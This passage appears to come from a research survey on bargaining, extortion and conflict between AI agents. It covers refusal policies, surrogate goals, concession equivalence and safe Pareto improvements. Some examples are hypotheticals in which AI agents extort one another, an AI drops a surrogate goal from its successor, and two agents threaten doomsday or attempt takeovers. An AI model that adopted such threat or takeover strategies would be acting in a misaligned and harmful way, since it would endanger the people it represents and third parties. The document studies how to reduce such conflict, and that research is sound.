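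This works well in clear cases, but it is harder to apply when two agents can't avoid each other, or when they disagree about what each would be entitled to without a deal. Someone who demands half the value of a cartload of silk, and says that otherwise both sides will get nothing, may be a partner who did half the work or a robber who will burn the silk. Baumann suggests that learning to detect threats reliably may be critical to preventing the worst outcomes from AI.

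Armstrong argues that it is easier to resist brinksmanship, his term for threatening to call off a deal unless one gets better terms. A reputation for calling off deals isn't useful, because other partners will make fewer and worse offers. But this also depends on those partners being able to deal with someone else. A commenter asked about Walmart, which can demand very low prices from its suppliers. Armstrong thought this was closer to extortion, since refusing to buy from a small supplier with no other customers would ruin it. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because Walmart loses nothing by turning down one supplier if it can find a cheaper one.

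An agent that mistakes extortion for bargaining will give in to extortionists, but if it makes the opposite mistake, it may end up in a conflict with someone who only wanted what they thought was fair.

### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Flat refusal is especially wasteful when two agents differ slightly about what is fair. The article *ultimatum game* considers two agents splitting $10. If one thinks $5 is fair and the other thinks $4.99 is, and both reject anything less than their fair share, they may end up with nothing over a difference of one cent.

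Yudkowsky's rule for responding to unfair demands, from the discussion of commitment races, is meant to avoid this. If both sides get nothing unless they agree, a side that considers an even split fair accepts a demand for a larger share, x%, with a probability just under 50/x. For a demand of 60%, 50/x is 5/6, as in the earlier example.

| Share demanded | Chance of acceptance, just under | What the accepting side gets on average |
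|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 99.8% | 49.8 |
| 60% | 83% | 33 |
| 70% | 71% | 21 |
| 90% | 56% | 6 |

A small disagreement therefore seldom leads to a breakdown. But a demand for 60% still leads to a breakdown at least one time in six, even if the other side honestly believes it deserves 60%.

Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), is that an agent should accept less than it considers fair only if the other agent also gets less than it would have from the fair split. This doesn't rely on chance. Suppose two agents get 8 each if they fail to cooperate. The first considers 12 each fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. If the first accepts 11, it rewards others for exaggerating what they are owed. But it can safely accept 10 if the second gets 11, because the second would have done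 better by agreeing to 12 each. Both get less than they could have, but more than 8.

Armstrong suggested wasting less by giving each side what the other considers its fair share, which here means 11 for the first agent and 12 for the second. A commenter objected that the second agent would then lose nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness. Even slight malice or a random error could lead it to insist on terms that hurt the first agent. In Yudkowsky's version, the second agent has a reason not to do this because it would lose something too, however little.

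Yudkowsky's rule of accepting some of the time also works for extortion, if the target treats a demand of zero as fair. Bob can then give in with a probability just below Alice's break-even point. That point was one third for her original threat, but about 5% for the version in which a refusal gives her only an 11% chance of having to press the button. The less a threatener loses by carrying out a threat, the closer the rule comes to flat refusal. A target following the rule would therefore rarely give in to a threatener that looks for the most suffering per unit of loss to itself. Bob also needs to know how much Alice would lose by carrying out her threat, and if he overestimates her loss, he will give in too often.

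### DiGiovanni's reply

Some people conclude from arguments like these that agents with a sound decision theory won't have serious conflicts, because such agents can commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and argues that it solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to it.

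The first possibility requires agents that commit before communicating to settle on the same policy independently. DiGiovanni points out that they may face high-stakes bargaining long before they are as capable as they could be. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may model a situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. There is also no single best way to bargain for all of them to discover, because what works depends on the opponent, and AI systems with different histories may have learned from different opponents.

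As for the second possibility, an agent that adopts the Fair Policy refuses to let the other side's demands shape its policy, because it doesn't want to be exploited. DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident that the other side won't do the same. The other side may make an unconditional demand because it expects many agents to yield to one.

The disagreement is partly about how many agents would lower their demands in response to a policy of refusal. Suppose that everyone demands 60 from an agent that always accepts and so gets 40. If it adopts Yudkowsky's rule, those who respond to the policy will demand only 50. The rest will still demand 60, and the agent will get an average of 33 from them. The rule is worth adopting if more than 40% lower their demands, whereas flat refusal is worth adopting only if more than 80% do. Now suppose that a breakdown also creates suffering that the agent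 considers as bad as losing 1,000, and that the other side loses nothing from this suffering. Yudkowsky's rule is then worth adopting only if about 95% lower their demands. The risk of suffering may therefore make a policy reckless even if it would be sensible when the worst outcome is getting nothing.

DiGiovanni raises a different problem for Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal. Suppose that Friendly, an aligned AI, offers to use the procedure with Clippy, a misaligned AI that doesn't mind conflict very much. Clippy declines because it expects Friendly to back down without the procedure, and thinks Friendly might demand more once the worst conflicts are ruled out. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have done if Clippy had declined, which may be hard.

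DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones, but he objects to relying on this. He answers the suggestion that the problem could be left to future AI systems by saying that people might lock bad decisions into early ones, for example by training them to follow the Fair Policy without other safeguards. His concern seems right, because the policy is worth adopting only if many agents would respond to it.

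### The effect on suffering

Refusal could reduce suffering by making threats unprofitable. Threateners would then have less reason to build the means of carrying them out, and fewer resources to do so. Yudkowsky's rule has the further advantage that a threatener can't improve its chances by threatening something worse, because the probability of giving in depends on the demand and the threatener's costs, not on how bad the threatened act is.

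However, refusal can increase suffering even if it makes threats rarer. Suppose threateners make 100 threats, 95 targets give in, and the threateners carry out the other five threats. If every target adopted a policy of refusal, the number of threats might fall by 90%, to ten. But if the threateners carried out all ten, twice as many minds would suffer as before. In general, if a fraction p of targets used to give in and threateners always follow through when targets refuse, universal refusal reduces the number of executed threats only if the number of threats falls by more than a fraction p.

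The threats that an agent still receives despite a policy of refusal would tend to come from the agents that refusal deters least, such as those that are spiteful or that committed to their threats too early. Refusing may still be the right policy, but it doesn't reduce the harm done if a threat is carried out.

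## Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make executed threats harmless. The target adopts a new goal whose violation causes no suffering, hoping that others will threaten this goal instead of what the target originally cared about. Baumann gives an example in which Alice is the target and Bob the threatener, the reverse of their roles in the button example. Bob can threaten to kill Alice unless she pays him. She therefore changes herself so that she cares more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm than about staying alive. Threatening to make the sphere now works better for Bob than threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

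In terms of utility functions, Alice replaces her original function U with

U′ = U + V,

where V is a large negative number if the sphere exists and zero if it doesn't. She keeps all her old goals, because U is still part of the sum.

People can't easily adopt surrogate goals. Baumann wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books are a human example, with the flag standing in for the country's success, but he calls this debatable. He thinks surrogate goals are more realistic for AI systems, whose developers could include them from the start.

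According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in 2017, in the first published post on the subject. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). In his version, the designers add a term to an AI's utility function so that the worst possible event is someone writing a particular meaningless number on a piece of paper. Extortionists would then threaten to write the number, and if a hardware fault reversed the AI's goals, the AI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper instead of suffering. Yudkowsky didn't think this would work, because he expected the AI to remove the extra term.

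### The same refusals, without the harm

In the earlier example, a threatener demanded 9. The 70% of targets that would lose 10 gave in, and the 30% that would lose only 4 refused. Now suppose that every target adopts a surrogate goal whose violation it minds exactly as much as the harm originally threatened, and that the threatener also loses 1 if it violates the surrogate goal.

| | Original goal threatened | Surrogate goal threatened |
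|---|---|---|
| Targets that pay | 70% | 70% |
| Threats carried out | 30% | 30% |
| Threatener's average gain | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Average payment per target | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Average harm to the original goal | 1.2 | 0 |

Measured by their original goals, the targets' average loss falls from 7.5 to 6.3. This reduction of 1.2 can understate the benefit, because it measures only how much the targets that refused minded the threatened act. If the act was to create suffering, the surrogate goal prevents all of that suffering, including any that the targets cared little about.

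The target's reason for refusing also makes no difference. If Alice and Bob bind themselves at the same moment, as in a commitment race, Bob still ends up making a sphere. A policy of never giving in, by contrast, helps only if it stops the threatener from making the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) notes that a surrogate goal also doesn't harm the threatener or require anyone to judge how strong each side's bargaining position is. A target that offered a fixed sum to be left alone would have to work out how much the threatener could otherwise have obtained.

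The weight a target gives the sphere matters, though. A target that would lose only 4 would start paying 9 if it came to dislike the sphere as much as a loss of 10. If a target that would lose 10 minded the sphere much less than that, the threatener would go back to threatening what the target really cared about.

### What makes a good surrogate goal

Changing one's goals is usually a bad idea because it means working toward the wrong thing. If Alice had chosen to dread gold rings, she would spend her life trying to rid the world of them. But platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm in diameter practically never occur, so she can ignore them until somebody threatens to make one. She could specify a temperature or a more complicated shape so that the goal interferes even less with her others. Baumann also considers a dormant goal, under which Alice minds the sphere only if someone makes it to carry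 out a threat. This requires her to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is as hard for her as for an agent that refuses to give in to threats.

A dormant goal would even let Alice choose something she originally considered wonderful. If Bob then threatened to bring it about, her refusal would lead to a very good outcome. The goal would have to be dormant because Alice would otherwise spend her time preventing the things she used to want. Baumann thinks this use of a dormant goal is particularly brittle.

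The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal was to prevent murder, Bob could violate both goals at once by killing her. Even if the goals are unrelated and Alice cares more about the sphere than about death, Bob may threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere, because he wants the threat to be as big as possible. Baumann therefore suggests that the badness of the sphere should increase with its size, without limit. Bob could then make a bigger threat by threatening to make a bigger sphere, instead of also threatening to kill her.

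Some threatened acts have side effects that a harmless substitute can't reproduce. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a punch that knocks an opponent out, so they can't hit back. Killing Alice might likewise remove a competitor, giving Bob a reason to prefer it to making spheres. This is less of a problem for threats to create suffering, because creating suffering minds on the threatener's own territory doesn't weaken the target.

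The new goal also has to be credible to the threatener. If Alice only pretended to dread the sphere and he believed her, she could ignore his threats and lose nothing. But he would threaten her life instead if he saw through the pretence, or if she really had changed and he took it for a trick. Baumann points out that she would then be no worse off than before, because she still cares about her life and responds to the threat as she always would have.

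Once Alice has changed, she has a reason to keep her new goal secret, since anyone who knows about it can use it against her. Baumann therefore thinks she should announce the change before she makes it. In a later post, Baumann discusses a harder problem, which is that people mostly judge what others want by watching what they do. Alice shows that she cares about her safety by looking both ways before she crosses the road, but she never does anything about platinum. The less a surrogate goal interferes with her life, the less evidence there is that she has it. She could spend money on hunting for spheres to prove that she cares, but that would be a waste by the standards of her original goals.

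AI systems could avoid this if others were able to inspect their goals or run faithful simulations of them, but present systems lack the transparency this requires. Threateners may also not bother to study each target. For example, someone in a fight aims for the face because people generally hate being hit there. An opponent who claimed to mind a light tap on the chest even more would struggle to convince anyone unless most other people reacted the same way. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests that this may partly explain why surrogate goals are rare among humans.

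### How attractive the new threat should be

A surrogate goal should ideally be threatener-neutral, meaning that it makes Alice neither more nor less attractive to threaten. Because making a platinum sphere is legal, unlike killing someone, the sphere may attract extortionists who would never have threatened Alice's life. But if the sphere is too difficult to make, Bob will threaten her life as before. The balance can also shift over time, since better mining technology might make platinum cheap or other industries might use it all up.

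Baumann suggests a rule that picks a different surrogate goal for each situation, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the original goal. Matching the two is fairly simple with the surrogate goal that Oesterheld and colleagues use. If someone threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about a business, the corresponding surrogate threat is to burn $100. For a threat to run suffering minds, the equivalent might be to run a meaningless computation on the same hardware for the same time. This would use as much energy, but someone would have to make sure that the computation didn't itself involve suffering.

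If the two threats are equally attractive, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the target could break the tie by giving in slightly less often to threats against its original goal. But a threatener too incompetent to notice the surrogate goal would then meet more refusals, and so might carry out more real threats. The target could instead make the surrogate goal slightly more attractive to threaten, which favours the threatener a little.

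Baumann also recommends adopting a surrogate goal before trying any measure that makes threats less profitable, such as a commitment never to give in. Threateners who wanted to punish the target for that commitment would then direct the punishment at the surrogate goal.

### Many targets at once

The problem becomes harder if several agents care about the same thing. Suppose Alice and four of her relatives would each pay $1,000 to save her life. Bob could get up to $5,000 by threatening to kill her. If all five then adopt different surrogate goals, and Alice's is to prevent the creation of a certain sphere, threatening to make that sphere would get Bob at most $1,000, because only Alice cares about it. Bob will probably go back to threatening her life.

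They could all adopt the same sphere, but this creates a different problem if their original goals only partly overlap. A cousin who hardly knows Alice would have to pay whenever somebody threatened one of the others. Baumann would like agents to choose surrogate goals that are as similar to one another as their original goals were, but he doesn't know how they could coordinate on this, since the choice of surrogate goal is so arbitrary. Some agents might also have an incentive to deviate. An unusual surrogate goal might attract fewer threats, while a popular one might bring allies powerful enough to suppress them.

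This matters especially for threats to create suffering. Many agents care about suffering wherever it occurs, so one threat can put pressure on all of them. If only one AI system adopted a surrogate goal, that would do little to deflect a threat also aimed at the others.

### When the threatener isn't sure

If both sides knew everything relevant, Alice would only have to make the sphere a tiny bit more attractive to threaten than her life. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, examines how much more she might have to concede if the threatener can only estimate how vulnerable each goal is. Vulnerability covers how much the target cares, what the threat costs to carry out and how third parties would react. Let X_i and X_s be the uncertain vulnerability of the initial goal and of the surrogate goal, and let u(x) be the threatener's utility from threatening a goal with vulnerability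 x. It threatens the surrogate goal only if

E[u(X_s)] > E[u(X_i)],

where E stands for the expected value.

If u is a straight line, the surrogate goal only has to be more vulnerable on average. In other cases the threatener's attitude to uncertainty matters as well. Baumann assumes that vulnerability has a lognormal distribution, which is plausible if it is the product of many independent factors. This means that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If u(x) = x^a for some positive a, the condition becomes

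μ_s + aσ_s²/2 > μ_i + aσ_i²/2.

He also considers u(x) = 1 − 1/x, which describes a threatener that does very badly if the goal turns out to be almost invulnerable and gains little from extra vulnerability beyond a certain point. The condition is then

μ_s − σ_s²/2 > μ_i − σ_i²/2.

Threateners will probably know much more about the original goal than about an unfamiliar surrogate. Suppose the original goal's vulnerability is known to be exactly 1. The table shows the average vulnerability that the surrogate must exceed under Baumann's conditions. One standard deviation means an error by a factor of about 2.7 in the middle column and 7.4 in the last.

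| Threatener's utility | σ_s = 1 | σ_s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| x | 1 | 1 |
| √x | 1.28 | 2.7 |
| 1 − 1/x | 2.7 | 55 |

A threatener that likes gambling will choose the surrogate goal even if it is less vulnerable on average. A very cautious one might choose it only if it were 55 times as vulnerable as the original goal, which could severely weaken the target's bargaining power. Baumann thinks a target can probably influence μ_s but not the threatener's uncertainty about it. He also says it isn't clear whether real threateners would be cautious enough to cause such strong trade-offs. This is a reason to prefer surrogate threats whose costs are easy to estimate, such as burning money, over exotic ones such as creating a platinum sphere.

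### When the threatener knows more than the target

A threatener may also have private information about how much it would lose or gain by carrying out each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this as a game in which the target can pay R or refuse. If the target refuses, carrying out a threat against the original goal gives the target a payoff of −T and the threatener a payoff of θ_O. For a threat against the surrogate goal, these payoffs are 0 and θ_S. Only the threatener knows θ_O and θ_S. Either can be positive, for example if carrying out the threat improves the threatener's reputation.

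Assuming that the surrogate goal is fully credible, the threatener will choose it whenever θ_S is greater than θ_O. If p is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

p · T · P(θ_S > θ_O).

But a threatener that finds it cheaper to violate the surrogate goal is also in a better bargaining position. In Nash's theory, each unit that the threatener saves on cost raises the payment by half a unit. Baumann multiplies this by α, which runs from 0 to 1 and represents how credible the threat is. The target's average bargaining loss is then

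α · E[(θ_S − θ_O)⁺] / 2,

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S both have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of θ_S is higher by μ. The probability that the threatener chooses the surrogate goal is then Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives some values, with α set to 1.

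| μ | Chance that the threatener chooses the surrogate goal | Average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

If the surrogate goal is neutral on average, half of all threateners will still threaten the original goal. Baumann concludes that a target can't both deflect most threats and keep its bargaining loss as small as it likes. A surrogate goal may not be worth adopting if the target would lose little from an executed threat.

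Surrogate goals could help much more against threats to create suffering, because T would be very large. If p · T were 1,000, for example, raising μ from 3 to 5 would make the target lose about 1 more in bargaining but save it about 17. However, the model assumes a fixed number of threats, and surrogate goals this generous to threateners would probably attract more of them.

### Concession equivalence

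An AI can get the benefits of a surrogate goal without caring about platinum spheres in general. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a narrower approach called concession equivalence. The Center defines a surrogate threat as a claim that, unless the target concedes, the threatener will do something that harms the threatener's own interests but not the target's original goal. The target's policy is concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is just as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal.

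The threatener then has no reason to insist on the real threat. If a surrogate threat is slightly easier to carry out, the threatener will prefer it, and any threat it carries out will be less bad for both sides. Neither side gains a reason to change its demands much. An AI with this policy would respond only to threats, so it would have no reason to interfere with people who burned banknotes as an art project.

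An agent that followed updateless decision theory wouldn't need to modify itself either. It would take threats against a sphere seriously if that was the best policy for achieving its original goals.

A target can compensate the threatener for the risk that the policy isn't genuine by responding to surrogate threats that are somewhat cheaper to carry out. For example, it might treat a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to spend $110 on negative advertisements. But a cheaper threat doesn't always make up for much doubt. In the numerical example, a threat against the original goal is worth 6.0 to the threatener. Suppose the threatener is 95% sure that the policy is genuine and expects the target to refuse otherwise. A surrogate threat then brings in an average of

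0.95 × 0.7 × 9 = 5.985.

Even if the threatener lost nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat, it would do slightly better by threatening the original goal. Making surrogate threats less harmful to the threatener helps more when it would lose a lot by carrying out real ones. If it lost 7 instead of 1 by carrying out the real threat, making that threat would be worth 4.2, and a surrogate threat it could carry out at no loss would be better as long as it was at least two-thirds sure of the policy.

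### Would the agent keep its new goal?

Yudkowsky objected that an AI wouldn't want to keep a surrogate goal. The AI would realise that nobody would bring about the strange event it dreads if its utility function didn't single that event out, so it would leave the event out of the utility function of any successor it built. He considered choosing an event that would occasionally happen even if no utility function singled it out, but he preferred not to give early AI systems any description of fates worse than death.

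Baumann accepts the problem and adds another version of it. Alice now dreads platinum spheres, so she has the same reason to adopt a second surrogate goal as she had to adopt the first. He replies that she could commit not to change her utility function again, for instance by valuing the new function for its own sake. A simple ban might be too strict, because she could later discover other good reasons to change it. He doesn't consider the problem insurmountable, and he thinks it doesn't arise for updateless agents.

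Dropping the surrogate goal wouldn't help Alice much against extortion. Bob would go back to threatening her life, and she minds that almost as much as a threat involving the sphere. Adopting a second surrogate goal is more tempting, because it would replace a threat she dreads with one she doesn't. This wouldn't endanger her life as long as Bob believed in her latest goal. But if he expected her to stop caring about whatever he threatened, he would threaten her life, because she is unlikely to stop caring about that. Committing to keep the surrogate goal would therefore help make it credible.

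### Would the target resist more?

In 2021, the researcher Vojta Kovařík formalised several objections to surrogate goals. His main objection was that they work as intended only if their existence doesn't change how anyone bargains. He illustrated this with a caravan carrying $10 worth of goods and a group of bandits. Each group needs $1 for food. If the caravan gives in to armed bandits, they trample $2 worth of goods and the two groups split the rest. If it resists, they destroy all the goods and both groups get hurt. The caravan's owner then promises that his guards will respond to unarmed bandits exactly as they would to armed ones. The table lists the caravan's payoff first.

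| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Guards give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Guards resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the guards give in as before, both groups gain when the bandits leave their weapons at home. But once the owner expects unarmed bandits, he can get 9 instead of 4 by ordering his guards to resist. The bandits may foresee this and bring their weapons. If they can't see the guards' orders, they may find banditry unprofitable and take up farming. That would be a good result in this case. But the threateners might instead be rangers who charge a toll and keep the forest free of monsters, and everyone could lose if they left.

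The promise can be broken without anyone intending it, because guards who resist will become more common if merchants copy whoever earns the most. Kovařík still guessed, with 75% confidence, that surrogate goals would turn out to be a reformulation of things people already do informally, with similar benefits and limitations. One possible example is a fight in which neither side tries to kill the other.

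Oesterheld answered that he and others working on the idea already knew about this condition, and that it wasn't as unrealistic as Kovařík suggested. If an agent changes its own goals, the new goals guide all its later decisions, including whether to resist. Alice really dreads the sphere, so she has no more reason to resist a threat to create it than she had to resist a threat to her life. The problem arises when somebody who doesn't mind the sphere keeps making decisions. For example, a person who plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years might train it to bargain more aggressively in the meantime.

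Oesterheld illustrated one solution with two people who send lawyers to negotiate for them. The clients sign contracts that pay each lawyer according to the surrogate goal, as if a threat with a water gun were a threat with a real one. The lawyers know that water guns are harmless but have a financial reason to treat them as dangerous, even if their clients beg them never to give in. Oesterheld conceded that a client might choose a more aggressive lawyer to begin with.

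A commenter argued that the promise should cover more than the response to a given threat, and that the caravan's owner should work out how often his guards would resist if all bandits were armed and then stick to that rate. Kovařík agreed that this would answer his objection but didn't see how people could make such a promise, because a world without surrogate threats might have developed very differently. He found it more realistic for very advanced AI. The objection therefore seems strongest where people keep control of how their AI systems bargain, and weaker where an agent with a surrogate goal makes all the relevant decisions itself. This is one reason it matters whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before or after its other commitments.

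### What extortion still costs

A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, since targets still give in as often and hand over as much as before. Baumann acknowledges this and adds that a malicious agent could become more powerful with the resources it extorts. The agent might use these resources in ways that cause suffering as a by-product, or to threaten agents that have no surrogate goal.

He replies that preventing the worst outcomes would already be a great improvement, and that targets can combine surrogate goals with other measures. Combining surrogate goals with refusal looks promising. In the earlier example, universal refusal doubled the number of executed threats, but the extra executions would do no harm if every threat were aimed at a surrogate goal. The target would have to refuse real and surrogate threats equally often, or threateners would choose whichever kind it gave in to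 more readily.

Surrogate goals offer little protection from agents that want the original harm for its own sake. Making a platinum sphere won't satisfy a sadist. It might satisfy an agent that only wants to frustrate an opposing AI, since an AI with a surrogate goal truly doesn't want the sphere to be made. But if the agent's spite is directed at the people the AI represents, it will still prefer to threaten something that hurts them.

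## Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies within a stated class. Compromises usually lack this property. An agent that was about to get 60% of a resource would lose by agreeing to split it evenly, so it has a reason to refuse. SPIs leave the agents' demands unchanged and change what happens if those demands are incompatible.

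Suppose two countries are about to fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning it as war would. Neither has to accept worse odds, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

### The Demand Game

The lottery works only if the countries agree on who would probably win. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that an SPI can exist even if nobody can predict how the bargaining would go. In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert with oil. Each country can invade the desert, leave it to the other but arm itself for defence, send only its leader to claim it, or leave it and stay unarmed. An armed country will invade an unarmed one. In the table, the rows are Aliceland's choices, the columns are Bobbesia's, and Aliceland's payoff comes first.

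| | Invade | Defend | Claim unarmed | Yield unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invade | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Defend | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Claim unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Yield unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The armed options strictly dominate the unarmed ones, meaning that each armed option is better for a country than either unarmed option, whatever the other country does. Without the unarmed options, the game is a version of Chicken in which war corresponds to the crash.

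Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts because it trusts their judgement more than its own. By default, it would tell the commission to do its best for the country. But even brilliant strategists may fail to settle which side should give way, so war remains possible.

Instead, each parliament can publicly bind its commission to play a different game if the other parliament does the same. In this game, each commission may choose only between the two unarmed options and must treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were a war. The parliaments could do this by paying their commissions according to the following table.

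| | Claim unarmed | Yield unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim unarmed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Yield unarmed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The condition matters because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how the commissions play:

- They never choose a strictly dominated option, and removing such options from the game doesn't change what they do.
- They play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if renaming the options, and changing the zero and the unit of each side's payoffs, turns one game into the other.

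Given the first assumption, only invading and defending matter in the original game. Reduced to those two options, it has the same numbers as the new game, with "invade" in place of "claim unarmed" and "defend" in place of "yield unarmed". Given the second assumption, both commissions will claim the desert in the new game exactly when both would have invaded it in the original, and each country then gets 1 instead of −3. If only one commission would have invaded, it now claims the desert unopposed, and the payoffs are 2 and 0 as before. If neither would have invaded, each country still gets 1.

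Each country therefore gains 4 whenever there would have been a war and loses nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium in which both commissions behave alike, each invades one time in four. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to work this out, because they could be just as sure of not losing if war were much more likely, or if one commission nearly always gave way.

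The assumption about dominated options is hard to dispute if the delegates are competent. The other assumption is more doubtful, because people often settle who gives way by customs or names that don't appear in a payoff table, and renaming the options could disrupt this. Kovařík's objection to surrogate goals also applies, since a commission that cared about its country as well as its pay might claim the desert more often once a clash was harmless. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by assuming that the delegates have no conflicting interests. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the Demand Game as something like a surrogate goal on both sides.

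The definition can also be written in symbols. Let Γ be the original game, let Γˢ be the game that the delegates receive instead, and let Π(Γ) be whatever outcome results when they play Γ. If u gives the original players' payoffs, then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty.

Both sides of the inequality use the countries' true payoffs, not the ones in the commissions' instructions.

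Some SPIs require only one side to change its delegate. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two robots that share a resource and choose between two projects, which their owners disagree about. Robot 1 always does better by stealing as much of the resource as it can, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both robots down. Robot 1's owner can commit it not to steal and tell it to value each combination of projects as if it were stealing from a guarded resource. Robot 2 then has no reason to stand guard. The robots choose projects as they would have before, but they get more done.

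It can be hard to tell whether a game has an SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the problem is NP-complete under their two assumptions, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. The problem becomes much easier if the players can invent new options that lead to any payoffs possible in the original game.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

The commissions' instructions have to be public before anyone acts. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other side can check once the game is over. In one version, the players agree in advance which outcome of the original game will follow from each result of a "token game". They then play the token game and carry out the agreed outcome.

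Suppose two firms are arguing over a joint project, and each will spend $1 million on lawyers however the argument ends. They could instead announce their positions directly and promise to carry out whatever result those positions would have led to with lawyers, even if that means abandoning the project. Each firm saves $1 million whatever the result, so neither has a reason to take a different position than it would have with lawyers. Afterwards, each can see whether the other kept its promise.

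This wouldn't fix the Demand Game if the countries announced their own claims. If they had agreed that clashing claims would give them 1 each, both would always claim the desert, because they would no longer fear a clash. The token game would no longer have the structure of the original, and a country that had expected to win the desert would refuse to play it. The commissions avoid this problem because they still treat a clash as a disaster.

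Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse, for three kinds of setting, how hard it is to tell whether an SPI exists. They find efficient methods for some cases and prove that others are hard.

### Programs that read each other's commitments

AI agents may be able to bind themselves without parliaments or commissions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program is therefore a conditional commitment. Players assign probabilities to the programs they might face and submit the program that does best on average given those beliefs, which may be wrong.

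Letting AI agents read each other's code isn't enough to prevent clashes. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The principals get 3 and 1 if the assistants agree on slot 1, 1 and 3 for slot 2, and 1 each for slot 3. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get nothing. Each principal thinks the other has probably submitted a flexible program, which insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that never does. The best reply is a program that never gives way, so both principals submit one and the meeting doesn't happen.

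DiGiovanni and colleagues add a fallback. A renegotiation program contains the program its owner would otherwise have used, which they call the default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs its default.
2. If both can renegotiate, it works out what would happen if the two defaults met.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it does its part in the improved outcome.
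4. If the proposals differ, it does what its default would have done.

With these programs, the assistants could still insist on slots 1 and 2, find that they would miss each other, and settle on slot 3. Let p be the pair of original programs, f(p) the pair with renegotiation added, and U the payoffs. Adding renegotiation is an SPI because U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more alarming example. Agents A and B are negotiating over which values to give a successor, and each will try to take over if they fail to agree. By default, A demands 50% of the successor's values no matter what, while B demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device.

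Suppose both agents add renegotiation. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. When they find that their demands clash, both propose that they attempt their takeovers without any doomsday device. This fallback is still a conflict, and a takeover attempt could be terrible for everyone else, but both agents prefer it to doomsday. They could improve on it by simulating the conflict and accepting the result, if each trusted the simulation.

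### Agreeing on which SPI to use

Agents can usually improve on a disastrous outcome in more than one way, and they may disagree about which to choose. In the Demand Game, each country would rather give up the desert than fight. Both would therefore be better off if war were replaced by an even division, by Aliceland getting everything or by Bobbesia getting everything. If each country insisted on the replacement that favoured it, they would face the same conflict again. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this difficulty, which researchers call the SPI selection problem.

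DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program proposes a set of outcomes it would accept, rather than a single fallback. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players don't have to bargain over this rule, because a player that dislikes it can change its set to compensate.

Each player can safely add to its set any outcome that is at least as good for it as the clash, but no better for the other player than that player's least favourite efficient outcome (or than the clash, if that was better for the other player). An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each principal values its less preferred slot at 1. Each principal can therefore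 accept anything that gives the other exactly 1, so slot 3 is in both sets.

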